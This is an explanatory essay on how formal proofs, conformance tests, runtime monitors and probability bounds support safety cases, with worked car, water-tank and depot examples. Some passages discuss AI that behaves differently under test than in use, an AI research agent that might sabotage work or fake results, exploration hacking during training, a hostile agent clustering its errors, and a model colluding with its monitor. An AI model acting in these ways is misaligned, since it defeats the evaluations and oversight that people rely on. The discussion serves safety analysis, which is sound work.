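Cybersecurity needs a simpler world model than a power grid or a hospital. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), focuses on attacks that consist only of sending bits through wires. A program's possible responses to such attacks are limited and can in principle be described completely. The call excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

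ARIA does not treat a proof as sufficient. In its call, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones, and that parts assumed to work in the proof may fail in use. The projects therefore run in eight-week cycles, with one week of each set aside for an independent team to try to break what the others have verified.

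## How modeling assumptions are tested

Before anyone takes a measurement, a proof assistant can list a theorem's premises and show which ones a derivation uses. With other automated tools, it can also help people find weaker premises that are enough, or a contradiction among the ones they have. People then have to judge the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, a short list that Miranda (2026) gives in *Asking the Right Question*. Finding out whether the assumptions are true of a real system takes observation.

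### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from definitions and abstract principles alone. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on one for decades. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, recount that Gödel showed a brief sketch of his argument to Dana Scott in confidence in 1970. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, and news of it spread. A different version, also dated 1970, later turned up among Gödel's papers.

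Scott's version leaves the word "positive" undefined and has five axioms:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that property is positive too.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

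"Necessarily" here means "in every possible world accessible from this one", and "possibly" means "in at least one of them".

The first step is to show that, for any positive property, something could have it. If nothing could, the property would necessarily imply every property, including its own negation. The negation would then be positive by axiom 2, which axiom 1 forbids. Together with axiom 3, this first step implies that a God-like being could exist.

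For any world w, some world v accessible from w contains a God-like being. That being exists necessarily by axiom 5, so every world accessible from v also contains a God-like being (the proof uses axiom 4 here). If accessibility always runs both ways, w is accessible from v, so w contains a God-like being.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014) that automated provers had confirmed each of these steps. Nitpick, a program that searches for small examples and counterexamples, found a case in which all the axioms hold, so they are consistent.

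Philosophers had criticized Gödel for relying on a strong modal logic called S5, in which every world is accessible from itself, accessibility runs both ways, and accessibility carries over along chains of worlds. The provers also found that the proof needs only accessibility to run both ways. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call the criticism "provably pointless", which goes a little too far, because a critic can still reject that one property, and Nitpick found a counterexample to the conclusion without it.

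Another result was that the axioms imply "modal collapse", meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. Anyone who is sure that some things could have turned out differently therefore has to reject at least one axiom. Deriving a consequence like this lets people test the axioms against their other beliefs, though not against the world.

### A contradiction that nobody noticed for forty years

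The axioms in Gödel's own 1970 manuscript contradict each other. The fault is in the definition of an essence, which the argument uses to define necessary existence. In Scott's version, an essence of a being is a property that the being has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. Gödel's manuscript omits the words "that the being has". The contradiction then follows in four steps:

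1. The empty property, which nothing can have, necessarily implies every property. It therefore counts as an essence of everything.
2. A being exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, every accessible world contains something with that essence. Nothing ever has the empty property, so a being can exist necessarily only in a world from which no world is accessible.
3. Necessary existence is positive, so something could have it. There must therefore be such a dead-end world.
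4. In a dead-end world every statement is trivially necessary, because there are no accessible worlds in which it could fail. Each positive property then necessarily implies every other property, so all properties are positive, which contradicts "but not both".

The inconsistency in Gödel's argument went unnoticed from the early 1970s until the prover Leo-II detected it in 2013, according to the abstract of *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016). The two researchers then took a long time to understand Leo-II's refutation and reconstruct it in Isabelle. Scott had included the words missing from Gödel's version because they seemed natural. Benzmüller notes in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) that Scott did not know they removed a contradiction.

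The 2022 paper also reduces the argument to three axioms: being different from oneself is not a positive property, any property implied by a positive property is positive, and being God-like is positive. If nothing had a particular positive property, that property would imply every other, including being different from oneself. The second axiom would then make being different from oneself positive, which contradicts the first. So every positive property belongs to something, and by the third axiom something is God-like. These axioms are consistent and avoid modal collapse. They also make the argument easier to reject, because anyone who accepts the first two can see immediately that the third implies that God exists.

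For the 2026 Lean version of this work, *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) ran `#print axioms`, which lists the premises a proof uses, on every theorem. Scott's proof that God necessarily exists uses all five axioms, while the proof that there is at most one God-like being uses only the first. Such a list may include premises the theorem doesn't need, because another proof might use fewer. An early Lean proof of Gödel's contradiction, for example, depended on the assumption that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic tactic happened to use it. Showing that a premise is indispensable requires a counterexample in which the other premises hold and the conclusion fails.

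These results are not evidence about God. The contradiction proves that the 1970 axioms cannot all be true, but adding a few words removes it. The three-axiom version is consistent, but Nitpick showed this using an imaginary universe with one world and one God-like being. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write that discussing the axioms critically "remains a human responsibility".

The stopping-distance theorem passes the same checks. Its hypotheses are consistent, and the proof uses every one of them. But the theorem assumes a dry road, and these checks don't test whether the road is dry.

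### Sensitivity analysis

Measurements cost money, so it helps to know which premises engineers must measure most accurately. In a sensitivity analysis, they change the premises and calculate how much the conclusion changes. For a car that begins to respond 12 m from an obstacle, they could change one premise at a time until the car no longer stops before reaching it.

| Premise | Assumed value | Value at which the car reaches the obstacle | Margin |
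|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 10 m/s | About 10.5 m/s | 5% |
| Deceleration | At least 5 m/s² | About 4.5 m/s² | 9% |
| Delay | At most 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 100% |

An error of a few hundredths of a second in the delay hardly matters, but a speedometer that reads 5% too low uses up the whole margin. Errors can also combine. A speed 3% higher than assumed is harmless by itself, and so is a deceleration 5% lower than assumed, but together they lengthen the stopping distance to 12.2 m.

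Testing individual combinations of speed, delay and deceleration would leave the values between them unchecked. A proof assistant can check a theorem that covers whole ranges, for instance that the car stops within 12 m at any speed up to 10.2 m/s, with any delay up to 0.12 s and any deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s².

The analysis does not show how likely any of these values is. It also covers only quantities that appear in the model.

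### Conformance testing

In conformance testing, engineers run the real system and check whether the model allows what they observe. In software, for example, Amazon compares Cedar's Lean model with the Rust program every night.

For physical systems, the model usually allows a range of behavior. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines the reachable set as everything the model can produce at a given time step. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every step and in every test case, its reachable set contains everything the real system can produce. Safety properties carry over from the model to the system exactly when this condition holds. The system doesn't have to produce everything the model allows, so a car that brakes better than the model requires still conforms.

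Suppose a model allows any deceleration between 5 and 8 m/s², and a car brakes from 10 m/s. After half a second the model allows speeds from 6 to 7.5 m/s, and after a full second, speeds from 2 to 5 m/s. Engineers measure 7.5 m/s and then 2 m/s. Both speeds are within their ranges, but in the half second between them the car must have slowed at 11 m/s², which the model does not allow.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares three tests that treat such cases differently. The car passes reachset conformance, which checks each measurement separately, but fails trace conformance, which requires a single run of the model to match all the measurements. Simulation conformance requires that the model can go from each measured internal state to the next in one step. The right test depends on the specification. Reachset conformance is enough for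 a limit on the car's speed at each moment, but a guarantee that passengers never experience more than 8 m/s² of acceleration needs trace or simulation conformance.

Engineers can also search for mismatches between a model and its implementation. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) proposes running both with the same inputs from the same starting conditions, measuring how far apart their outputs are, and searching for the inputs that maximize this distance. Its running example is a car's fuel control system. Such a search can find a rare mismatch much faster than random tests, but it does not show how often the mismatch would occur in normal use.

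If a test fails, the engineers can widen the model and redo the proof. After measuring a deceleration of 3 m/s² on wet asphalt, they could assume at least 3 m/s² and start braking 17.7 m from the obstacle. If every test passes, they have evidence for the model but no proof of it, because, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* notes, conformance can be checked for a finite number of samples but not proved in general.

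### ModelPlex

No set of tests covers every future drive, so engineers can also keep checking the model while the system runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives these checks from the verified model.

The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller chooses the flow into or out of the tank, up to 1 litre per second, and chooses again at least every ε seconds. If the tank can hold m litres and contains x, the proof requires an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next choice.

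An obvious check would be whether the water is still below the rim. But by the time this check fails, the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex uses three other monitors. Take a tank that holds 100 litres and contains 99.8, with a choice every half second:

- The controller monitor checks each choice before it takes effect. Here it blocks any inflow above 0.4 litres per second.
- The model monitor compares what happened with what the model allows. At an inflow of 0.2 litres per second, the level should be 99.9 litres after half a second. A reading of 99.97 means that something is wrong with the model, the valve or the sensor, unless the engineers have allowed for that much error.
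- The prediction monitor allows for limited deviations in advance. If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1 litres per second, it permits a choice of at most 0.3.

When a monitor's condition fails, a fallback that people have already verified takes over, such as closing the inlet.

The conditions look simple, but it is easy to get one slightly wrong by hand. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover to derive them and to prove that the verified model allows any step that satisfies them. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the machine code that runs the monitors, and tried the result on ordinary robotics hardware. While the robot runs, only the accuracy of the model of its physical surroundings is left to check.

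Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses a verified model of a bouncing ball to show why modeling assumptions need testing. Renaming the model's file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" would not make any car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumes that a bounce loses no energy. A real ball that lands at 5 m/s might leave the ground at 4 m/s, and a monitor that compares the ball's motion with the model would detect the difference.

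In this case the alarm is harmless, because the theorem's conclusion, that the ball never rises above its starting height, is also true of a ball that loses energy. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe.

The guarantee also needs a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer write that safety guarantees are impossible without one. Without this limit, their monitors would still detect deviations whenever they take a reading, but the fallback might come too late.

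### A monitor for the car

For the car, a model monitor could check every 0.1 s whether full braking has reduced the speed by at least 0.5 m/s. On the wet road, the software sends the brake command 12 m from the obstacle, and the brakes take hold at 11 m. A tenth of a second later, the speed has fallen by only 0.3 m/s, and the monitor correctly raises an alarm. The car is now 10 m from the obstacle and needs another 15.7 m to stop. Its only fallback is to brake, which it is already doing, so it still hits the obstacle.

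The monitor helps only if it detects the low friction while at least about 17.7 m remain. One way is to brake hard for a moment when the obstacle is still 20 m away. Gentle braking would not reveal the low friction, because even a wet road allows a deceleration of 2 m/s². If the car slows less than the model predicts, it keeps braking and stops with 2.3 m to spare. Otherwise, it drives on.

This test would jolt passengers before every obstacle. It also measures grip on the road under the car, but the car will need to brake on the road ahead, where there may be a puddle. On ice, with a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the car needs 101 m to stop, so an alarm at 20 m leaves no safe fallback. Even with enough room ahead, braking hard may be unsafe if another car is close behind.

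If the engineers are confident that the deceleration never falls below 3 m/s², the car can start braking at 17.7 m every time and needs no friction test. The advantage of a monitor is that it could let the car drive closer before braking when the road is dry.

### What a run of successful tests shows

The confidence that the deceleration "never" falls below 3 m/s² has to come from somewhere, usually from a finite number of tests. Suppose each test stop fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n stops is

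(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of n stops without a failure is 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, which is about 0.05. After n stops without a failure, 3/n is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance.

With 300 perfect stops, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. To lower that bound to one in a million, the engineers need about three million perfect stops, or nearly six years of testing at one stop a minute around the clock. If one stop fails, they need about 4.7 million stops in total for the same bound.

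Measuring the deceleration provides much more information than recording only whether the car stopped in time. If 100 stops average 8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², then 5 m/s² is six standard deviations below the average. On a bell curve, a value that low has a probability of about one in a billion. But the bell curve is another modeling assumption, and 100 stops provide almost no evidence that it holds so far from the average. If all the stops took place on dry asphalt, the estimate also doesn't apply to wet roads.

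The 3/n bound does not assume a bell curve, but it does require independent trials drawn from the conditions of use. Three million stops by one car on one sunny test track do not meet either requirement. If one stop in ten will be on a wet road, and the car always fails there, the real failure rate is 10%, whatever the bound from the test track. Similarly, if 100 million of Cedar's nightly random tests reveal no mismatch, the bound is three in 100 million, but only for the mix of inputs that the test program generates.

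### AI systems that change the conditions

An AI system can change the conditions of use after testing. For example, a car's brakes may be too weak for a steep cobbled alley. Human drivers avoid the alley, so only one stop in ten million happens there. Engineers sample three million stops from ordinary traffic, probably see no failure, and correctly conclude that fewer than one stop in a million fails in that traffic.

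Then the company installs an AI route planner, which finds that the alley saves time and sends the car there for one stop in a hundred. The failure rate rises 100,000-fold, to 1%, although the car and its brakes are unchanged. This can happen even if accidents are not the planner's goal, as long as it optimizes for something that the tests did not hold fixed. The engineers would need to run new trials with the planner in charge, and repeat them after any update that changes its choices.

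A system may also behave differently in tests than in use. The 3/n bound then applies only to its behavior in tests, and more tests of the same kind will not help. For example, in 2025 Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect which kind of chip they are running on. A developer could test such a network on one kind of chip, see three million correct answers, and then install it on another kind where it is wrong every time. The result shows that a test has to match the conditions of use even in details that seem irrelevant to the task, though it does not show how often training produces anything similar.

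Runtime monitors have the advantage of checking the system while it is in use. Platzer describes putting a controller that learns by trial and error inside a verified monitor. If the controller requests an unsafe action on the road, the monitor blocks it, even if the controller behaved well in tests.

Monitoring works for actions that the verified model can classify as safe or unsafe from sensor readings. The car's monitor needs only distance, speed and time, but a monitor for medical advice would have no comparable readings.

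## How much a checked proof should add to confidence in safety

Before people deploy a system, they have to judge how likely it is to cause harm. A checked proof and tests of its assumptions both provide evidence for that judgment. Basic probability limits how much the proof can add to confidence in safety while its assumptions are in doubt.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Let X be the event that the system causes harm. Let A be the event that all of the proof's assumptions hold, so that its specification covers the harm in question and its model fits the real system. Either A holds or it does not, so

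P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing P(A) and P(X | not A) with 1 can only increase the right-hand side. Therefore

P(X) ≤ P(X | A) + P(not A).

Suppose a checked proof limits the driverless depot vehicle's risk of injuring someone to one in a million per trip if the world model is right. If the world model has a 5% chance of being wrong, the bound on the overall risk is 0.000001 + 0.05, or about 5%.

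A more reliable proof checker barely lowers the upper bound on the probability that a system is unsafe. This bound is the sum of the chance that the world model is wrong and the chance that the checker accepted an invalid proof. If the first is 5% and the second is one in 1,000, the bound is 5.1%. Reducing the chance of a checker error to one in a million lowers the bound to 5.0%, while halving the doubt about the world model lowers it to about 2.5%.

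The 5% is hypothetical, and the real figure can be much higher. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which language models wrote formal models of games. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. Some of the differences may be harmless, but others, such as an invented bid level, change the quantities a safety proof would cover.

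A theorem depends on all of its assumptions, so the doubts about them add up. Ten assumptions with 0.5% doubt each give a total doubt of 5%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method, because the result for a large argument is nearly always very low confidence. In one of their examples, a company has to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and take a dangerous AI function offline, all within a week. Assessors put their confidence in the three steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, which leaves no confidence. Multiplying the three figures gives about 22%, which is the right calculation here because each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The sum is still a valid worst case when nobody knows how the assumptions are related.

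Some safety researchers object that such numbers give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. For the depot, a rough number is enough, because the doubt about the world model is at least 20,000 times the proved risk whether it is 2% or 10%. Better evidence about the model would therefore add far more confidence than a better proof.

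### Flawed arguments for tiny risks

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same equation to scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

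A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is as low as one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

A safety argument can have flaws in its theory, its model or its calculation. A proof assistant protects mainly against flaws in the calculation. In 1954 physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A machine-checked calculation from the same model would have given the same wrong prediction.

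Another of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had estimated that the risk of it destroying the Earth in one particular way was less than two in a billion per year. Their analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of an error in each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw. A proof assistant could have ruled out errors in the calculations. But the flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in 2005, after the collider had run for five years, was in the model. The analysis treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence that natural collisions of this kind are safe, without accounting for observers existing only where their own planet has survived.

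Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. The original argument was flawed, but its reassuring conclusion may well have been right.

### What happens when an assumption fails

When an assumption fails, the proof's guarantee no longer holds, but this does not necessarily mean that anyone will be harmed. For example, suppose a stopping-distance theorem assumes that a car's brakes decelerate it by at least 5 m/s², but they manage only 4.6 m/s². The theorem no longer applies, but the car still stops within 12 m.

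The 5% bound for the depot vehicle assumes that a wrong world model makes an injury certain. If a wrong model instead led to an injury on only one trip in 1,000, the overall risk would be about 51 in a million per trip. About 50 of those 51 would still come from the possibility that the model is wrong.

The equation also shows how much the proof adds. Suppose engineers put the risk per trip at one in 100 if the model is wrong and, before the proof, at one in 1,000 if the model is right, because the software may have a design fault. The overall risk is then about 0.145%, and the proof reduces it to about 0.05%. But if they already had good reason to put the risk from a design fault at one in 100,000, the proof reduces the overall risk by less than 2%. A proof is therefore most valuable for complicated software with many places for mistakes, such as the seL4 kernel, in which verification uncovered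 144 defects.

To reduce the remaining risk, engineers need evidence or safeguards that do not depend on the proof's assumptions, such as a fence around the vehicle's route. If the proof leaves a 5% doubt about safety, the fence leaves 10%, and the two fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.5%. Anything that could defeat both, such as a worker who climbs the fence and runs at the vehicle faster than the model allows, makes this figure too low.

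Experience with the running system also helps. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive nearly the same bound for engineers who are confident, but not certain, that a system's failure rate is below some value. The bound is severe without other evidence, since an engineer must be 99.91% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000 to treat a rate of one in 1,000 as certain.

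However, a fairly short run without failures lowers the bound considerably. For the depot vehicle, 1,000 trips without an injury lower it from 5% to about 0.002% per trip. If the vehicle injured someone on most trips, people would have noticed almost immediately. The worst remaining case is a wrong model that leads to an injury about once in 1,000 trips, which is rare enough that 1,000 trips could pass without one. As with the 3/n bound, this holds only if the trips resemble later use.

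Engineers can also design a system to depend less on any one component. The software in the safety system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was originally allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met this limit. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the less strict limit, and later tests supported the claim that the software met it.

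### When a proof lowers confidence

Adding a proof to a set of tests usually increases confidence, but not always. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety argument with one part based on testing and another on verification. In one plausible example, adding the verification reduced the doubt to a third of its previous level. But both parts can depend on the same specification, and Littlewood and Wright found cases in which a successful second part reduced confidence.

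In an invented example, engineers who have tested a system are 90% sure that its specification is right. They are 99% sure that the system is safe if the specification is right, but only 50% sure if it is too weak. Their overall confidence in safety is therefore about 94%.

They then look for a proof. With the weak specification, they would always find one. With the right specification, they would find one half the time if the system is safe, and never if it is unsafe. If they find a proof, their confidence should fall to about 91%, because finding one is partly evidence that the specification is weak. Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often such cases arise in practice. An independent review of the specification would reduce the danger.

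### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) divides doubts about a safety case into two kinds. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Epistemic doubt is about what people know of the system and its surroundings. It includes doubt about whether the premises are true and whether the formal conclusion means what people take it to mean.

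Rushby argues that proof assistants and similar tools can largely eliminate logic doubt, so reviewers can concentrate on epistemic doubt. For the depot vehicle, the chance that the checker accepted an invalid proof is logic doubt, and the 5% doubt about the world model is epistemic.

Evidence from aviation supports this emphasis. Rushby reports that every software-related incident in commercial aircraft came from faulty requirements for the wider system, or from a mismatch between the system requirements and the software requirements. But aircraft software gets unusually thorough checks, so this does not show that programming errors are rare elsewhere.

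Rushby recommends reducing epistemic doubt by stating simple limits instead of building detailed simulations. A simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in given circumstances, which is more than a safety case needs, but it gives the maximum stopping distance only indirectly. People can check a claimed maximum more easily than all the equations behind a simulation.

Rushby would also allow expert judgement into the formal argument as a labelled step, justified "because an expert says so". In Lean, such a step could be an explicit hypothesis, which reviewers could remove to see which conclusions no longer follow. Rushby expects it to be much harder to show that the experts have thought of every hazard than to show that what they wrote down is true.

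### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, shows how theorems might fit into a safety case for advanced AI. The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre, sends back a paper, and starts afresh after each task. Its developers train it through debate to give correct answers.

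The sketch has four main claims, which rely on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Mathematical support | Experiments and observation | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible | A proof that good enough debaters exist without needing unrealistic amounts of computation | Signs that further training brings little improvement | Whether training finds such debaters, and whether they hold back good strategies |
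| An agent that debates this well is rarely wrong | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one | Trial debates that compare human judgements with known answers, and tests of the AI models that imitate human judges | Whether the answers are stable, and how much human bias is acceptable |
| Its error rate stays low during use | None specific to this claim | Checks that developers keep training it often enough | What to do where even a few errors are dangerous |
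| A low error rate cannot cause a disaster | A calculation of how many harmful actions to expect | Experts' analysis of how many harmful actions sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage, and coordination between separate tasks |

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch before the theorem for their preferred protocol, prover-estimator debate, was public. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the theorem the following month, and it provides part of the mathematical support for the first two claims. A lack of stability should reduce the number of answers the protocol gives more than it reduces safety, because the protocol is designed to reject unstable arguments.

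A machine-checked version of the theorem would remove doubt about the logic of those parts, but the largest gaps are elsewhere. One is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids some strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. They also leave the box for evidence of stability blank.

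Suppose a reviewer put their doubt about exploration hacking at 30%, about human judges at 20% and about the theorem's proof at 1%. Checking the proof in Lean would lower the sum of these doubts from 51% to about 50%.

Even the calculation in the last row depends on errors being independent. An agent that takes 10,000 actions per task with an error rate of 0.1% makes ten errors per task on average. If sabotage takes 50 harmful actions and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is negligible. But an agent that makes 50 errors in one task out of five, and none in the others, has the same average, and a hostile agent might well concentrate its errors this way.

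Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They also suggest that a proved limit on the error rate should lead people to put significant weight on the system not being severely misaligned. This may be reasonable, but such a theorem would not establish it, because it also depends on whether the remaining errors are mostly harmless, which needs separate evidence.

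### Whether proofs get too much credit

Critics worry that a formal proof makes a safety claim look stronger than it is. *FCP* (2026), which proposes a way to verify what language models produce, defines "false assurance" as certifying that a system meets a requirement when it does not meet that requirement as people intended it. This can happen even when the system satisfies the formal version. People can then easily overstate the result, as in the brochure that promised a proof about the Viper chips.

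*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether irrelevant mathematics impresses readers. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%) and experience of reading research. Each participant read the abstracts of two published studies, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated each study's quality from 0 to 100. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, included an added sentence with a meaningless equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

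On average, the equation raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points. The increase was 6.6 points among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 with other degrees, such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the abstract with the equation scored 1.3 points lower, which is consistent with no effect.

The result probably does not apply to experts who review a proof in their own field. The figures for the technical group are consistent with an increase of about 3 points at most, and a safety review takes much longer than the participants' five minutes. But many people who decide whether to deploy an AI system are not experts in formal proof. Eriksson's participants who had read over 100 research reports were also at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100.

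Unlike a nonsense equation, a checked theorem is true and usually relevant, so the likelier mistake is to think that it covers more than it does. Eriksson cites a related study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. This suggests that knowledge of the particular subject protects a reviewer, which is another reason to include reviewers who know both the system and Lean.

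Defenders of formal methods have two good replies. One is that a proof narrows a dispute to particular premises. People who disagree about whether the depot vehicle is safe can stop arguing about its software and measure the floor's grip. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that the limits of a proof are "the conditions under which formal evidence is meaningful" rather than weaknesses.

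Informal arguments also rest on unchecked assumptions, which are harder to see than those in a machine-checked proof. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one framework for not spelling out the many assumptions it acknowledges safety cases need. For a safety case that relies on automated monitoring, the missing assumptions might include that a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning, and that the model does not collude with its monitor.

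Both replies are right about premises that appear in the formal statement. They apply less well to assumptions outside the proof file, for example, that the speed sensor measures the speed of the car rather than of its wheels. They also don't help a manager who reads only the word "proved".

### What to state when citing a checked theorem

A safety case that cites a checked theorem should therefore give the theorem's limits next to its conclusion. For the stopping-distance theorem, the entry could look like this:

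| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim in ordinary words | At up to 10 m/s on a dry road, the car stops within 11 m. |
| What the claim leaves out | Running children, and collisions from behind. |
| The formal statement and its review | `stops_within_11`, with all its definitions. A Lean expert and a brake engineer reviewed it together. |
| How people checked the proof | Two up-to-date, independent kernels accept it, and it uses only Lean's standard axioms. |
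| The evidence for each assumption | For the brakes, 300 stops on dry asphalt, all at 5 m/s² or more. There were no tests on wet roads. |
| The remaining doubt | Up to 1% of stops on dry asphalt may fall short of 5 m/s². The chance of driving on a wet road is unknown. |
| What happens if an assumption fails | With an obstacle 12 m away, the car still stops at 4.6 m/s². At 3 m/s² it hits the obstacle at almost 6 m/s. |
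| When the claim lapses | In rain, or after a change of tyres, brakes or route-planning software. |

If an assumption is a known idealization, the safety case should also explain why it is acceptable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sorts such assumptions into harmless falsehoods, useful assumptions and "defeaters", which are objections that could invalidate the argument. One safety case assumed that AI systems would be as stealthy in use as people are in similar scenarios. The paper classes this assumption as a defeater.

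The last row of the table matters because a theorem stays true after the system changes, even if its assumptions no longer fit the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI alignment safety cases for concentrating on justifying a finished system at deployment. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For a checked theorem, this means naming someone who will retest the assumptions after each change and withdraw the claim if the assumptions no longer hold.
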